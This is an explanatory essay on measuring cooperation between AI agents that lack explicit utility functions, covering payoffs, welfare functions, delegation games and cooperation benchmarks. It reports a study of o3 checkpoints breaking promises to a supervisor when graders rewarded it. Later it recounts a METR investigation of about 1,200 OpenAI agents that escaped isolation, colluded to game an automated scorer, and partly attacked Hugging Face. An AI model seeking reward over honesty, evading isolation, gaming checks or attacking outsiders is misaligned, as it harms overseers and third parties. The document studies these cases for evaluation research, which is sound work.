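# Evaluating cooperation without explicit utility or reward functions

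## What measures of cooperation assume, and what is missing without a utility function

Agents cooperate when they act so as to do better together than they would separately. An agent here is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm, a trading program, or a large language model assistant that carries out tasks for its user. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a field of research on cooperation and described its problems as those in which agents could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so.

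To measure joint welfare, an evaluator needs some account of how well each agent does. The usual account is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that the agent's choices can be described as picking the outcome with the highest number. Most standard measures of cooperation start from these functions, whatever their origin. Dafoe and colleagues say their field "takes the fundamental preferences of agents as given", and they leave to alignment research the job of making an AI's preferences what people intend. A language-model agent comes with no such function, so an evaluator must assign it a score, infer its preferences from what it does, or find a measure that needs neither.

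### The standard picture

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes game theory as the basic language for settings in which several agents each pursue their own objectives. A game consists of players, the actions available to each player, an outcome for every combination of actions, and a utility function for each player.

Suppose two firms share one machine, and each has an assistant that schedules its jobs. The firm is the assistant's principal, the party it acts for. For each time slot, both assistants choose simultaneously whether to yield or claim it. The table shows the number of jobs each firm finishes and two ways of combining those numbers.

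| Assistant A | Assistant B | Jobs, firm A | Jobs, firm B | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yields | yields | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| yields | claims | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| claims | yields | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| claims | claims | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose each assistant wants only to finish as many of its own firm's jobs as possible. If the other yields, claiming brings 5 jobs instead of 3. If the other claims, claiming brings 1 instead of 0. Claiming is therefore the dominant action, meaning that it is better whatever the other does. Two such assistants both claim and finish one job each, when they could have finished three each by yielding. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of four payoffs, from highest to lowest: lone defection, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and lone cooperation. Here those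 payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both claiming is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. Some definitions also require the payoff for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here 3 is more than the average of 2.5, so the assistants cannot do better by taking turns to claim than by both yielding.

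Defining a prisoner's dilemma requires only the order of each player's payoffs. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) found numerical payoffs awkward when writing such scenarios for *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, so they specified the players' preference orderings instead.

However, the argument depends on what the assistants want. Jobs finished are payoffs, meaning scores that the example's rules assign to outcomes whether or not anyone cares about them. Suppose both assistants care about the total number of jobs the machine finishes. If the other assistant yields, yielding gives a total of 6 and claiming gives 5; if the other claims, yielding gives 5 and claiming gives 2. Yielding is better either way, so there is no dilemma. Or suppose each assistant cares only about finishing more jobs than its rival. Then one's gain is exactly the other's loss, so they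 have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues place games on a spectrum from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict, and this example can fall anywhere on it without any change in the job counts. So an observer who sees both assistants yield can't tell from the job counts whether they resisted a selfish temptation to claim or simply wanted the highest total.

Suppose the evaluator does know that each side wants jobs. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no party can do better without another doing worse. Endriss (2012) points out in *Fairness and Efficiency Criteria* that checking this takes only ordinal information (which outcome a party prefers), not cardinal information (by how much). He also calls it a very weak criterion. The example supports him, since three of the four outcomes (all but mutual claiming) are Pareto-efficient, including both of those in which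 one firm finishes nothing.

To rank the other three, the evaluator needs a social welfare function, a rule that combines the parties' interests into one score. The utilitarian version adds their utilities and the Nash version multiplies them. Both rank mutual yielding first, but the product penalises one-sided outcomes much more. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019), in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, place the product between the utilitarian sum and the egalitarian rule of maximising the smallest utility. They add that rescaling one party's utilities can change which outcome has the highest sum, but not which has the highest product. The original Nash bargaining rule multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each gets if they reach no agreement. If mutual claiming is the disagreement point, mutual yielding scores 2 × 2 = 4, and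 the one-sided outcomes are excluded because the yielder gets less than the 1 it would get without an agreement.

Measures of cooperation build on the parties' payoffs. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) treats a fully cooperative policy as one that maximises a welfare function with equal weight on each agent, and offers the sum and the Nash product as candidates. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) scores an AI by its "altruistic regret", which is the partner's total shortfall, over all rounds, from what the partner would have received at a Pareto-efficient benchmark. If there are several benchmarks, the measure uses the one worst for the partner. Neither quantity is defined until someone specifies each party's payoff for every outcome.

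Rough estimates of the agents' utilities may not be enough. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower choice. Each agent's utility is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level. If they tie, they split the bonus. When both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, but its partner then does better by dropping to 5. In the only equilibrium, both choose 0 and get 2 each. An evaluator who missed the bonus would see a game of pure common interest and expect top quality. With finer quality levels, the same collapse happens even when the bonus is an arbitrarily small part of the total.

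### Three ways to lack a utility function

"This agent has no utility function" can mean several things, and they leave the evaluator with quite different problems.

The agent may have a utility function that no outsider has written down. For example, a conventional scheduling program might score every slot and pick the highest-scoring one. If the vendor keeps the code secret, the evaluator's only problem is getting access to the scoring function.

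An agent may also compute no score at all and still choose as though it did. For example, an assistant could follow a fixed list of rules (yield if the other firm's queue is longer, otherwise claim) and happen to make the choices that would maximise some number. The Encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* says that rational choosers in general "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility and need not do so explicitly. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* likewise denies that the theory presupposes precise numerical strengths of desire inside the agent. A utility function of this kind summarises the agent's choices. It predicts them well as long as the rules keep producing choices that fit it, but an evaluator has no guarantee that they will in a situation the rules were never meant for.

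In the remaining case, no utility function fits. Suppose the jobs at stake stay the same and the assistant is not indifferent between them, but it claims whenever its prompt lists "claim" first and yields whenever the prompt lists "yield" first. No ranking of outcomes produces that pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that many experiments, most of them since the mid-1960s, have also challenged expected utility as a description of how humans choose. A fitting procedure returns numbers even when no utility function fits, so researchers should test whether any utility function fits the choices before estimating one.

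### When a utility function fits

Decision theorists have worked out which conditions an agent's preferences must meet for a utility function to represent them. Two conditions are enough if the agent is ranking finitely many outcomes, and two more are needed if it is ranking gambles.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two outcomes. The assistant has some view on "3 jobs for each firm" against "5 for mine and none for theirs", even if the view is indifference.
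- Transitivity: the comparisons line up. An assistant that prefers 5 jobs to 3, and 3 jobs to 1, also prefers 5 to 1.
- Continuity: a middling outcome is worth some gamble between a better and a worse one. There is some chance of 5 jobs, with 0 otherwise, that the assistant would swap evenly for a certain 3.
- Independence: adding the same risk to both sides does not reverse a preference. If the assistant prefers a certain 3 jobs to a coin flip between 5 and 0, it still does when a power cut is equally likely to ruin either plan.

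According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a preference relation over a finite set of options has an ordinal utility function exactly when it is complete and transitive. This function represents only the order of the options. Any renumbering that keeps the order works equally well, so averages of the utilities are meaningless. For example, if four options have utilities of 0, 1, 3 and 5, an even gamble between the first and last averages 2.5, while an even gamble between the middle two averages 2. Replacing the 5 with 3.5 keeps the order of the options but lowers the first average to 1.75, which reverses the ranking of the gambles.

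Preferences between gambles make the numbers cardinal, by a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Suppose 0 jobs has utility 0 and 5 jobs has utility 1. If the assistant finds 3 certain jobs exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of 5 jobs and a 1/4 chance of none, the utility of 3 jobs is 0.75, whereas a utility proportional to the number of jobs would be 0.6. So even a wholly selfish assistant can have utilities that are not proportional to its jobs, in which case adding up jobs is not the same as adding up utilities. The zero and the unit of the scale remain arbitrary, which is a problem when adding one agent's utility to another's.

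These conditions are stronger than they look. If "preference" means only what an agent chooses, completeness holds automatically, because the agent must do something. But if it means a judgement that one option is better, completeness can fail, because an agent may have no such judgement. An evaluator who makes an assistant answer "yield" or "claim" a thousand times gets a complete record but learns little about whether the answers reflect a ranking.

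The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an assistant would trade a morning slot for a noon slot and a noon slot for a night slot, and would then give up the night slot plus one finished job to get the morning slot back. It wanted to make every trade, but it ends with the slot it started with and one fewer finished job. Philosophers still disagree about apparent exceptions. Larry Temkin has argued that what matters most about an option can depend on the alternatives, so preferences may reasonably be circular. John Broome replies that if the context really changes an option, the option's description should include the context, and the preferences are then no longer circular.

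An evaluator needs to apply Broome's reply with care. If "claiming when the prompt lists it first" and "claiming when the prompt lists it second" count as different options, then the erratic assistant above does have a utility function, but that function is useless for predicting how the assistant will share a machine. Saying that a utility function fits is informative only if the evaluator has first specified which outcomes count as the same.

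### Why training and prompts do not settle the matter

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn more of a numerical reward, which the designer specifies. A researcher who simulates the shared machine might give each learner one point per finished job, then treat the points as the learner's utility and compute any welfare measure from them. This shortcut has some justification in the simulation because the learner has trained on the same game and the evaluator knows exactly what the training selected for.

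This shortcut is not available for a language-model agent. Most of its training consists of predicting text, and the reinforcement learning that follows covers many tasks with different graders (the automated processes that score the model's outputs). Those scores may have had nothing to do with jobs on a shared machine.

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) raises a more general objection to inferring utilities from rewards. It argues that reward shapes a network during training, but that this does not make reward the network's goal. By Turner's definition, an agent that pursued reward would reliably choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Earning high reward in training does not show that an agent would make that choice. Turner limits the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards actions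 that earned reward. Even for these methods, the claim isn't guaranteed to hold, because training might produce a network that has learned to plan for reward.

What a given model pursues must then be found by experiment, and Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, they took saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning and trained each further on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty while the leadership values finishing the task. The models then faced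 a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late copy broke the promise 87% of the time after the first set and 9% after the second. An early copy broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

The late model's behavior thus depended heavily on what the grader appeared to reward, and the early model's depended on it much less. Both came from the same training run, so a description of the rewards would not have revealed the difference. The run included no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to released products. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input, so a model that seeks reward on coding tasks may not do so when it shares a machine.

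A prompt often states a goal outright, but that goal is an instruction, and part of the evaluator's task is to find out whether the agent adopts it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) builds an experiment on this distinction. Its agents earn revenue for the tasks they submit, and passing information to another agent neither costs nor earns the sender anything. Every agent is told to maximise the group's total revenue. The instruction therefore favours sharing, while the agent's own revenue gives it no reason to share or withhold. The paper calls this mismatch the "instruction-utility gap". An agent that withholds information has failed to follow its instruction, but that doesn't make it selfish, since it gained nothing by withholding.

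The shared machine raises the same difficulty. Firm A's assistant is prompted to "finish as many of our jobs as you can", and it yields the machine to firm B. It may give weight to firm B's interests, it may have interpreted the instruction as including staying on good terms with a neighbour, or it may not have worked out that claiming the machine would serve firm A better.

### Capability, propensity and exploitable altruism

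If the assistant merely failed to see the advantage of claiming, its yielding is not evidence about its motives. Of two calls for proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* concerns what a system can do, and *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* concerns what it tends to do. Yielding is evidence of a cooperative propensity only if the assistant could have worked out the advantage of claiming. An evaluator can check this separately, for instance by asking the assistant which action would finish the most jobs for its own firm.

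Neither capabilities nor propensities are cooperative in themselves. The foundation warns that many of the capabilities are dual-use. For example, skill at predicting the other assistant's next move is as useful for grabbing slots as it is for coordinating. The foundation makes a similar point about propensities, giving the example of punitiveness, which can support cooperation in one context and contribute to conflict in another.

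The foundation also separates cooperativeness from pure altruism. Its example of a pure altruist is an agent that always cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas, which others can exploit and which it thinks few people would deploy. An agent's exploitability is how much others can gain at its expense by departing from cooperative play. Over ten slots on the machine, an assistant that always yields finishes no jobs against one that always claims, which finishes 50. An assistant playing tit for tat yields in the first slot and afterwards copies the other's last move. Against the constant claimer, it loses the first slot and then claims, finishing 9 jobs to the claimer's 14. The claimer would have finished 30 if both had always yielded, so by always claiming it finishes 20 more jobs against the unconditional yielder and 16 fewer against tit for tat.

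A test that pairs each assistant with a copy of itself misses all of this. Two unconditional yielders finish 30 jobs each, and so do two tit-for-tat players, so the sum and product are the same for both pairs. The difference appears only against an opponent that tries to take advantage, which is why the foundation asks for propensities that lead to mutually beneficial outcomes even when such "exploiter agents" are present. Counting those 20 extra jobs as exploitation also assumes that the yielding firm minds having finished none. Whether it does depends on what the firm wants, and its assistant may or may not want the same thing.

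## Deciding whose interests count and which game is being played

An evaluator who scores the two scheduling assistants must first decide whose interests to count. The score could represent the payoffs (the jobs finished), the interests of the two firms, or the preferences the assistants reveal. If each firm values all jobs equally and each assistant wants exactly what its firm wants, the choice makes no difference.

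In other cases, the best outcome depends on how outcomes are judged. Suppose firm A needs all 5 of its jobs tonight, while firm B's jobs are routine and can wait a week. Suppose also that experiments show that both assistants prefer whatever ends their exchange of messages soonest, which happens when both claim. The most jobs, 6, are finished if both yield. The firms do best if A claims and B yields. The assistants prefer that both claim, which finishes the fewest jobs.

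### Payoffs, principals and agents

Payoffs are useful because anyone can check them and they are the same for every assistant, so an evaluator can compare two models without a theory of either model's preferences. The behaviour is harder to interpret. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, argued that experimenters are usually premature when they claim, as they often do, that human subjects violate Nash equilibrium, because the experiments reject only a joint hypothesis about the subjects' preferences, rationality and knowledge. The same caution applies to an assistant that yields when claiming would finish more jobs.

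Firms deploy the assistants to serve their own interests, so those interests are the natural standard for a good outcome. Firms can also say what they want, but they may do so strategically. If firm B learns that urgent jobs count for more, it has a reason to call its jobs urgent. And knowing what the firms want doesn't explain why their assistants yielded or claimed.

The assistants' own preferences, if they have any stable ones, help an evaluator predict what the assistants will do next, but they are a poor standard of success. By that standard, two assistants that like short conversations would get a perfect score for claiming every slot, even though their firms would finish one job each.

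For most evaluations, it makes sense to judge outcomes by the principals' interests and use the agents' preferences to explain their behaviour. Payoffs can stand in for the principals' interests if the evaluator has reason to think the principals care about them.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) formally models the interests of principals and their agents separately. In a delegation game, each principal hands its decisions to one agent, and only the agents act. The model contains two games with the same moves, one with the agents' utilities and one with the principals'. The agents' utilities determine how they play, while the principals' utilities determine how good the result is.

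In one example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car gets utility 6 from the autobahn and 2 from the beachfront road, minus a congestion penalty if both cars choose the same road. The passengers have different tastes.

| First car | Second car | Cars' utilities | Passengers' utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| autobahn | autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| autobahn | beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
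| beachfront | autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| beachfront | beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

The autobahn is the dominant choice for both cars, so both take it. The passengers get a total of 5, when they could have had 10 with the first car on the beachfront and the second on the autobahn. The cars' own payoffs don't single out that outcome, because they total 8 whichever of the two cars takes the beachfront.

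Sourbut and colleagues distinguish failures of control, in which an agent does not act as its principal would want, from failures of cooperation, in which the agents do not work well together. Either can come from problems with alignment (what the agents want) or capabilities (how well they pursue it). For example, two self-driving cars might each choose a route for a passenger. If the first takes the autobahn because it doesn't share its passenger's taste for scenery, that is a control failure due to misalignment. If the second takes the beachfront because it miscalculated the best route, that is a control failure due to limited capabilities. The cars may also cause congestion, either because they cannot plan and communicate well enough, which is a cooperation failure due to limited capabilities, or because each wants the autobahn to itself, which is one due to misalignment.

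### The four measures

Each kind of failure has a measure that runs from 0 to 1.

Individual alignment compares an agent's utilities with its principal's. The zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so the comparison must first remove both. Suppose an assistant wants to maximise the total number of jobs, but the firm it works for wants only its own. Over the four outcomes of the shared machine (both yield, only the other claims, only this one claims, both claim), the firm's utilities are 3, 0, 5 and 1, and the assistant's are 6, 5, 5 and 2. In their experiments, Sourbut and colleagues subtracted each list's mean, then divided the result by its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the two resulting lists, so it ranges from 0 for exactly opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. Here the distance is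 about 1.10, so the alignment is about 0.45.

Individual capability measures where an agent's reply falls on a scale from its worst reply (0) to its best (1). Against an assistant that yields, a selfish assistant gets 5 by claiming and 3 by yielding. If it tosses a coin, it gets 4 on average, so its capability is 0.5. The measure doesn't depend on why the agent fell short.

Collective alignment measures how close each agent's utilities are to those of an imaginary agent that cares about the whole group. Agents with stronger preferences count for more. The score is about 0.08 for two selfish assistants on the shared machine and 1 for two assistants that both maximise the total.

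Collective capability measures how far the agents overcome their selfish incentives. Let B be the highest average utility the agents could reach, N their average in the worst Nash equilibrium, and E their average in the worst outcome their individual capabilities allow. The agents have collective capability CC if their average utility is at least E + CC × (B − N). Perfectly rational agents have E = N, so their CC is the share of the gap between N and B that they close. For two selfish assistants, N is 1 job and B is 3, so if they average 2 jobs, CC is 0.5.

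All this is meant to explain the principals' welfare regret, which is the best average utility they could have had minus the average utility they got. The table compares two pairs of assistants that always choose their best reply and make no agreements.

| | Both selfish | Both maximise total jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment with own firm | 1 | 0.45 |
| Collective alignment | 0.08 | 1 |
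| What they do | both claim | both yield |
| Firms' welfare regret | 2 | 0 |

The firms do better with assistants that share less of their outlook. Sourbut and colleagues generalize the bad case by proving that, in a prisoner's dilemma, principals with perfectly aligned and perfectly capable agents can lose almost as much as it is possible to lose. High collective alignment doesn't rule this out either. In a game much like Conitzer and Oesterheld's service-quality example, collective alignment approaches 1 while regret approaches its maximum.

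### What determines the principals' regret

The main theorem puts an upper limit on the regret:

Regret ≤ (4K/n) Σ Mᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(N − E) + (1 − CC)(B − N)] + R

The first term grows as each agent's individual alignment IAᵢ with its principal falls. Mᵢ is the strength of that principal's preferences, n is the number of principals, and K is a constant that depends on how the evaluator measures distance. The terms in square brackets are the agents' own losses from individual mistakes and from failing to cooperate, and r converts these losses into the principals' units. R accounts for agents whose utilities exaggerate or understate their principals' stakes by different amounts.

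R is needed because perfect alignment and perfect capabilities guarantee only a Pareto-efficient outcome, not the principals' highest welfare. Suppose assistant A gets a utility of 10 for each job its firm finishes, and assistant B gets 1 for each job its firm finishes. Both score as perfectly aligned because the measure ignores units. But if they cooperate perfectly to maximise the sum of their utilities, A claims every slot and B yields, since this gives a total of 50, compared with 33 if both yield. The firms then finish 5 jobs instead of 6, and B's firm finishes none. Sourbut and colleagues regard the relative strengths of the agents' utilities as a kind of implicit fairness judgement, which may differ from the one an evaluator would make for the principals.

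They describe good alignment and capabilities as "both necessary *and* sufficient" for good outcomes in general. This holds for guaranteeing good outcomes, but a particular game can go well without them. The two assistants that maximise total jobs have an individual alignment of 0.45 and produce no regret. The theorem's limit on their regret is above 7, even though the game's worst possible regret is 2.

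Sourbut and colleagues also simulated random games. They held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games of about ten outcomes for each value. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure, and alignment mattered more than capabilities. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the theoretical limits became looser. No AI system took part, and the program that generated the games knew every utility, so the simulations support the mathematics but are not evidence about how deployed assistants behave.

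### Which utilities the framework still needs

An evaluator of real assistants won't know the whole game, so Sourbut and colleagues asked what the evaluator could estimate from a sample of outcomes. Alignment was fairly easy to estimate, because the evaluator can compare the principals' and agents' utilities over the sampled outcomes. Capabilities were much harder to estimate. To judge how well agents did, the evaluator must know what else they could have achieved, and agents with fixed capabilities may never produce those other outcomes. Observing agents only together also doesn't show how well each would do alone.

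If no utility is negative, one can derive upper limits from observations of the agents acting both alone and together. For example, collective capability is at most the lowest welfare the agents reach together divided by the highest. If two assistants' average ranges from 2 to 3 jobs, their collective capability is at most 2/3. This limit depends on where zero is set. Adding 100 to every utility changes no preference but raises the limit to 0.99.

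A more basic limitation is that these estimates require every principal's and agent's utility for each observed outcome. The method fills in missing outcomes but does not infer anyone's preferences. The measures differ in what the evaluator must supply.

| Measure | Utilities needed |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | the principal's and its agent's, each on any scale |
| Individual capability | the agent's, on any scale |
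| Collective alignment | all agents', on a common scale |
| Collective capability | all agents', on a common scale |
| Welfare regret | all principals', on a common scale |

Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge that artificial agents' "utility" and "welfare" in the everyday sense may be absent or unknown. They suggest thinking of cooperation as Pareto improvement instead, which avoids comparing one agent's gains with another's but still requires the evaluator to know which outcomes each agent prefers.

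Without that knowledge, the evaluator can't tell which capability the assistants are showing. Suppose two assistants both yield. If they are selfish and chose independently, each picked its worst reply, so their individual capability is 0. If they are selfish but could make a binding agreement, their yielding may show perfect individual and collective capability. If they both care about total jobs, they did what they wanted and needed no agreement.

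### The same payoffs can make different games

Which game the assistants are playing also depends on their preferences. Suppose each assistant values its own firm's jobs plus w times the other firm's jobs. Assume for now that the evaluator knows the weight w, since estimating it from behaviour is a separate problem.

Against an assistant that claims, yielding gives 0 + 5w and claiming gives 1 + w, so yielding is better if 5w > 1 + w, which means w > 1/4. Against an assistant that yields, yielding gives 3 + 3w and claiming gives 5, so yielding is better if w > 2/3. These thresholds divide the possible weights into ranges, and the table gives one example from each.

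| Weight w | Both yield | Yields to a claimer | Claims against a yielder | Both claim | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.5 | chicken |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | no dilemma |

When w is below 1/4, claiming is always better and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. This includes mildly spiteful assistants, with weights between −1 and 0. Between 1/4 and 2/3, the game is chicken, in which each player wants to claim if the other yields but would rather yield than have both claim. The right move then depends on what the assistant expects the other to do. With w = 0.5, it should yield if it thinks the other has a more than 1/3 chance of claiming, and claim otherwise. So it may yield to one opponent and claim against another without its values changing. Above 2/3, yielding is always better.

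The assistants may also have different weights. If A has w = 1 and B has w = 0, A always yields and B always claims. Firm A finishes nothing and looks exploited, but its assistant gets a utility of 5, its second-best result, and would gain nothing by claiming back. A test that measured only the assistant's satisfaction would miss the firm's loss.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, generalised the upper threshold. They add α times the total payoff to each player's own payoff and find the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total payoff becomes a Nash equilibrium. On the shared machine, an assistant that switches from mutual yielding to claiming gains 2 jobs but lowers the total by 1, so α must be at least 2. At α = 2, each assistant gives its own jobs a weight of 3 and the other's a weight of 2, which is equivalent to w = 2/3. *Altruism and Fair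 Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the same idea but gives each player (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times the total. With two players, this α equals w.

Apt and Schäfer's example of a prisoner's dilemma has a level of 1, or w = 1/2, but they show that a prisoner's dilemma can have any positive level, however its equilibrium compares with the best outcome. An evaluator who specifies only the order of the payoffs, as Chan and colleagues did, therefore leaves open how much an agent must care about others before it cooperates. Apt and Schäfer suggest reading the level as a measure of the players' willingness to cooperate. That seems misleading for evaluation, since anyone can calculate the level from the payoffs without observing the players. It measures how much concern for others the game requires, rather than how much the players have.

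The label "defection" has the same problem. An evaluator can see that an assistant claimed, but calling this defection implies that the assistant took a selfish gain at the expense of a better joint outcome. With w = 0.5, it may have expected the other to yield or guessed wrong. With w = 1, claiming goes against its own preferences and looks more like a mistake. Sourbut and colleagues go further and say that defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, where the numbers already include everything the agents care about and every way they could coordinate. Better cooperators would not be in that game. Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting that the assistant claimed, or by saying "defection in the job-count game" if they want the familiar term.

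### People left out of the count

All these measures count only the parties that the evaluator included in the game. Apt and Schäfer's example of Cournot competition, in which rival firms choose how much of a product to make, shows how much this can matter. The firms are the only players, so social welfare is the sum of their payoffs. Apt and Schäfer note that the price is higher in the social optimum than in the Nash equilibrium, where competition pushes it down. Customers, who pay that price but are not players, would see this social optimum as a cartel.

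The shared machine can work the same way. Suppose a third firm, C, has no assistant and uses whatever machine time is left over. It finishes no jobs when A and B both yield, 2 when one of them claims, and 6 when both claim, because the scheduler then gives most of the slot to C. Counting only A and B, mutual yielding is still the best outcome, with 6 jobs finished against 2 under mutual claiming. With C included, mutual yielding still finishes 6 jobs but mutual claiming finishes 8. Mutual claiming also becomes Pareto-efficient, since every alternative makes C worse off. Whether mutual yielding is cooperation or collusion therefore depends on whether C's interests count.

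*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, examines a much larger case, a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on computer-security tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together on getting the automated scorer to pass them anyway. They divided up the work, developed norms for coordinating it, and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. About 700 went on to take part in the attack. METR cautions that it relied heavily on often-unreliable AI agents to analyse the records.

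The agents cooperated impressively, judged by how well they served one another's aims. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to produce information for the "collective". METR reports that agents sometimes did so when they already believed that the scorer would disqualify them. They had little to lose in those cases, so their participation is weak evidence that they gave others' interests a high weight. How much an agent sacrifices depends on what it thinks it is giving up, and the payoffs in the test's design don't show that.

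The verdict reverses once the evaluator counts the interests of OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI was the principal of all the agents, so the case does not fit Sourbut and colleagues' model, which assigns one agent to each principal, but it was clearly a failure of control. Hugging Face was neither a principal nor an agent, so the welfare regret would not include its losses. An evaluator can include known outsiders, such as firm C, from the start, but finding the others requires reviewing what the agents did and whom it affected.

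## Scoring cooperation by observable outcomes

Once evaluators have decided whose interests count, they most often deal with missing utility functions by assigning the agents a goal. They pick something countable (points, finished tasks, how much of a shared resource is left), tell the agents to pursue it, and score the group by how much it gets. They don't have to find out what the agents want, but they still have to choose a unit, the top and bottom of the scale, the agents' partners and the number of runs, and any of these choices can change the conclusion.

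Four studies made these choices differently. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) turns the board game Diplomacy into a test of cooperation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which agents met partners and situations their builders had not seen. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares rules intended to make cooperation worthwhile for the agents. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut) studies agents that can help one another without giving anything up.

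| Study | What it counts | Assigned goal | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukobi and colleagues | welfare points | most points for oneself | copies, then exploiters |
| Smith and colleagues | cooperative strategies | mutual gains | strangers and copies |
| Tewolde and colleagues | game payoffs | most points for oneself | every mix of six models |
| Yadav and colleagues | finished tasks | most revenue for the group | copies |

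### The unit and the ends of the scale

On the shared machine, an evaluator could count the average number of jobs per firm in each slot. The score could be 0 when each firm finishes 1 job, as happens if both assistants claim, and 1 when each finishes 3, as happens if both yield. Tewolde and colleagues scale their payoffs in this way:

Score = (average payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect)

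Three pairs of assistants that behave very differently would all score 0.75. In the first pair, both assistants yield in three quarters of the slots and both claim in the rest. In the second, they take turns claiming. In the third, assistant A always claims and assistant B always yields, so firm B finishes no jobs. Each pair averages 2.5 jobs per firm.

Mukobi and colleagues chose a score that penalises one-sided results. In ordinary Diplomacy, seven players use military units to capture supply centres, and one player wins. In Welfare Diplomacy, the game ends after a fixed number of years and nobody wins. Each winter, a player earns welfare points equal to the number of centres it controls minus the number of units it keeps. A player with five centres and two units earns three points. Disbanding units earns more points but tempts neighbours to take the centres.

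The group's score is the root Nash welfare, which is the nth root of the Nash product:

Root Nash welfare = (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

Here uᵢ is player i's welfare points per year and n is 7. Taking the root puts the score on the scale of one player's points. On the shared machine, the first two pairs would score 2.5 and the third would score 0. The measure is very sensitive to the worst-off player. Seven Diplomacy players who each earn 7 points a year score 7. If one earns only 1 point, the score drops to 5.3, and if that player earns nothing, the score is 0 however well the other six do.

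The top of the scale is harder to find in a complicated task than in a two-by-two game. In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, ten copies of one model hold different pieces of information. Each agent has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces. In each of 20 rounds, an agent can request pieces, send copies of its pieces and submit tasks as often as it likes. To find the top of the scale, the researchers ran a script that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every task as soon as it can. Each task takes two rounds, so the script should finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks, and it averaged 204.

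The script is a sensible benchmark, but its score is probably not the maximum. The rules appear to let every agent send all its pieces to everyone in the first round, without waiting for requests. Each later task would then take one round instead of two, and the group could finish nearly twice as many. So the best model's "79% of the ceiling" is 79% of what the script achieved and may be less than half of what was possible, though this doesn't affect the ranking of the models.

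The bottom of this scale is less controversial. If the agents start with equal shares of the 100 pieces, each has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of already holding the four it needs for a task, so a group that never shares finishes almost nothing. In Welfare Diplomacy, by contrast, players can earn points without cooperating, so Mukobi and colleagues added an agent that moves at random for comparison. Many of their language-model agents scored no better than the random one.

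### Copies, exploiters and strangers

Mukobi and colleagues first had each model play all seven powers. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 both beat the random agent, and GPT-4 scored highest. These models are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good example of how much the choice of partners matters.

To find out whether others could take advantage of the agents, they estimated exploitability:

Exploitability = max over coalitions C of the min over members i of [uᵢ(C exploits, others play as usual) − uᵢ(all play as usual)]

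The term in brackets is what a member gains by joining the exploiters. For each coalition, the formula finds the smallest gain of any member, since exploiting has to benefit everyone involved. It then selects the coalition where this smallest gain is largest.

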